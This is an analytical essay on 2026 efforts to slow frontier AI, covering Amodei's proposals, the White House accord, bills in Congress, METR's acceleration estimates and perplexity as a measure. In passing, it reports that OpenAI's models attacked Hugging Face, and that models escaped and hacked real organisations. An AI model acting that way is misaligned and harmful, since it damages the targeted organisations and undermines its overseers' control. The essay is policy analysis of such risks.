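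The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, it prescribes procedures instead of results. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could comply fully and still speed up. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". On the same day, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more independent.

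Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, Amodei wrote in November. Their usefulness for a slowdown depends on what they are allowed to see and publish. That month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and that Amodei had named as a suitable evaluator, published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Anthropic did not let METR examine how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, and did not let it publish the company's own view of its progress on fundamental breakthroughs. Rivals would want these facts before trusting that Anthropic had slowed down.

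### Talks with China and bills in Congress

In September the White House also announced a dialogue with China on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it would not show either government how fast the other was developing AI. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

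Members of Congress have made several proposals, but none has become law. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Congressman Ted Lieu linked the petition to a bill for an AI kill switch. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three other major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to Amodei's plan. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is too late if Amodei's warning about the next six to twelve months is right.

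### What the companies have slowed

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, with proposals for legislation and steps Anthropic would take on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, when a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Amodei said Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had forced the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

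After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next, while still letting the company sell the model and study its safety.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much difference these steps would make. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favors a much longer slowdown. In the project's model, the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though this is probably a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait after every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by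 about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges.

Amodei and Lifland may both be right about the six weeks, because a company can lose a good part of its lead by starting a training run late while the field as a whole barely slows. The delay is a fairly weak signal to rivals, since outsiders did not see it happen and a company might put off a training run for ordinary engineering reasons and later describe the delay as restraint. The waiting period is a better test, because embedded evaluators could check the dates.

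OpenAI seems to have paused too, though it is unclear how much. Axios reports that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced the company to pause model training. In the disclosure Nolan quotes, OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model involved, which it had never meant to release. That is a narrower step than pausing training, though OpenAI could have done both.

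### Twice the speed

METR's assessment suggests that these steps are small. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mainly because the company was using AI in its own research. Kahn reports that METR was unsure of the figure, thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, and saw nothing to prevent further acceleration.

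If progress has doubled and stays at that speed for a year, a company that stopped all its research for six weeks would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. To return to its old annual pace, it would have to stop for half the year, or for 12 weeks if the increase is only 30 percent. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model, not all its research. METR's estimate is for October, so it can't be used to judge the effect of the measures Amodei announced in late November.

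In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. In version 3.0 of the policy, the company had designed this threshold to match its definition of a highly capable model, the kind covered by its two promises to delay, which depend on competitors. Neither promise seems to apply. Amodei says the leading companies are only months apart, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model. It can hardly have strong evidence that all its competitors are careful either, after a summer of break-ins.

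### Perplexity as a yardstick

A joint slowdown also needs an agreed measure of speed. In late November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity. He was responding partly to news that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been a famous open problem for more than a century.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (in practice, to pieces of words). Suppose a passage has three words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. For a passage of *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity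 is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*). Lower perplexity is better, and models have generally become more capable as their perplexity has fallen.

An agreement based on perplexity might prohibit training, before a certain date, any model that scores below a certain level on an agreed text. This would specify how much to slow down and by when, which Anthropic left out in June. Many existing rules are instead based on the computing power used in training, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit on it allows more capable models over time. A limit on perplexity would not, because it measures the result of the training.

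A limit on perplexity would have its own problems. A company could train on the test text or something similar, so an auditor would have to keep the text secret and change it often. Companies also divide words into pieces differently, which makes raw scores hard to compare, although converting them to a score per character mostly solves this. More seriously, much recent progress comes after pretraining, when developers reward a model for solving problems or teach it to use tools. This training can make a model far more capable without improving its perplexity, and the limit would give companies a strong incentive to do more of it.

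### Sincerity and share sales

Many observers noticed that Anthropic was calling for restraint while preparing to sell shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed confidential plans for a share sale, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before the June statement. Anthropic's warning that its product may soon improve itself also advertises the product.

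Publicity explains the later events less well. Employees of rival companies had no reason to help Anthropic sell shares. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". This was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic announced its delay and waiting period less than two weeks after its shares began trading, too late to raise the sale price, and the news might have worried its new shareholders. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence either way, because companies must disclose serious risks to investors.

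Sacks's charge of regulatory capture fits only some parts of Amodei's plan. Strict export controls would hold back Chinese competitors, and large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones. But a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mostly restrict whichever company is ahead, which is often Anthropic. Lotz reports that Amodei wants states to be free to go further than any federal law, whereas companies looking for protection usually want one federal standard that overrides the states. In its scaling policy, Anthropic also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork.

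Conditional cooperation is the better explanation overall, though a somewhat generous one. Amodei and Hassabis said much the same thing in January, when they were under little public pressure to do so, and Anthropic has since taken several steps alone. But no company has made a proper conditional pledge to slow by a stated amount if particular rivals do, even though such a pledge would require little of the company if the rivals refused. Companies may fear competition law, but that is a less convincing excuse for Anthropic now that Altman has said OpenAI can act without an exemption.

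Berkowitz suggests another motive, that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A company could have this motive and still be sincere, because one that wants a slowdown and expects a law will naturally try to influence that law.

### A real pause as a message to China

Lifland and his colleagues accept that Amodei means well but think he is asking for too little. They want to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

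Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Much of his disagreement with Lifland is about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down only in the US would not be enough. If the lead is less than a year, Amodei's plan has a similar problem, because under his own rule the democracies could not take the extra year or two unless China slowed too.

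A full pause would be a much stronger signal than a six-week delay, because a government that only wanted China to slow down would be reluctant to give up its own lead to send it. But the signal would have to come from the United States government, since Chinese leaders have no reason to think that Anthropic speaks for Trump. It would also work only if China wanted a joint slowdown. Reagan's government did not match Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing because it did not want a joint halt.

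Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how it would respond. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Since then, Chinese officials have said that the two countries should keep AI under human control, which is encouraging but commits them to very little. Lifland's plan allows for failure, because the United States would resume development if the talks broke down. How much the United States would lose by trying depends on how quickly it could tell that the talks had failed.

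### What the break-ins changed

Very similar calls got very different responses before and after July. Hassabis and Amodei met with sympathy at Davos in January, while Anthropic's call in June drew suspicion about its share sale. Then OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and within eight days OpenAI had endorsed a petition for the tools needed to slow down. The petition's organizers had presumably begun work before the break-in became public, but the incident probably brought in many of the signatures and much of the attention.

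Lawmakers mostly cited the incidents. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer said he supported the petition because models had escaped and hacked real organizations. On September 3, the sponsors of three state AI laws called the summer's events a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). An Anthropic researcher added to the alarm by resigning with a dire public warning shortly before Amodei's first essay. Congressional elections were also less than two months away, data centers had become unpopular, and some members of Congress were already begging the House speaker to keep them in session to deal with AI. The bills would probably exist without the companies' calls, but the calls made it harder for opponents to say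 that only outsiders were worried.

The White House accord also owes more to the incidents than to the developers' calls. It includes a request that companies make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino notes that this followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The requirement for outside evaluators resembles Amodei's first step and may have come from it. But Trump opposed new safety rules, and a voluntary accord five weeks before an election let him respond to the public's fears without imposing any. The hotline with China was also meant for incidents, and the two governments had their own reasons to talk.

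The calls had their greatest effect on what the companies said and offered to each other. Altman and Hassabis answered Amodei's essay by name, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators as a direct result of Anthropic's promise to do so. That is a gain because evaluators could one day verify a slowdown. OpenAI's pause in July, however, was a response to the break-in and came before the petition appeared.

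It is harder to tell whether the public call caused Anthropic's six-week delay. The company cited security and alignment, and it might have waited for those reasons alone. But Amodei had said publicly in September that everyone must slow down, and Sacks had dared Anthropic to go first, so Amodei would have found it awkward to publish a second essay with no action to report.
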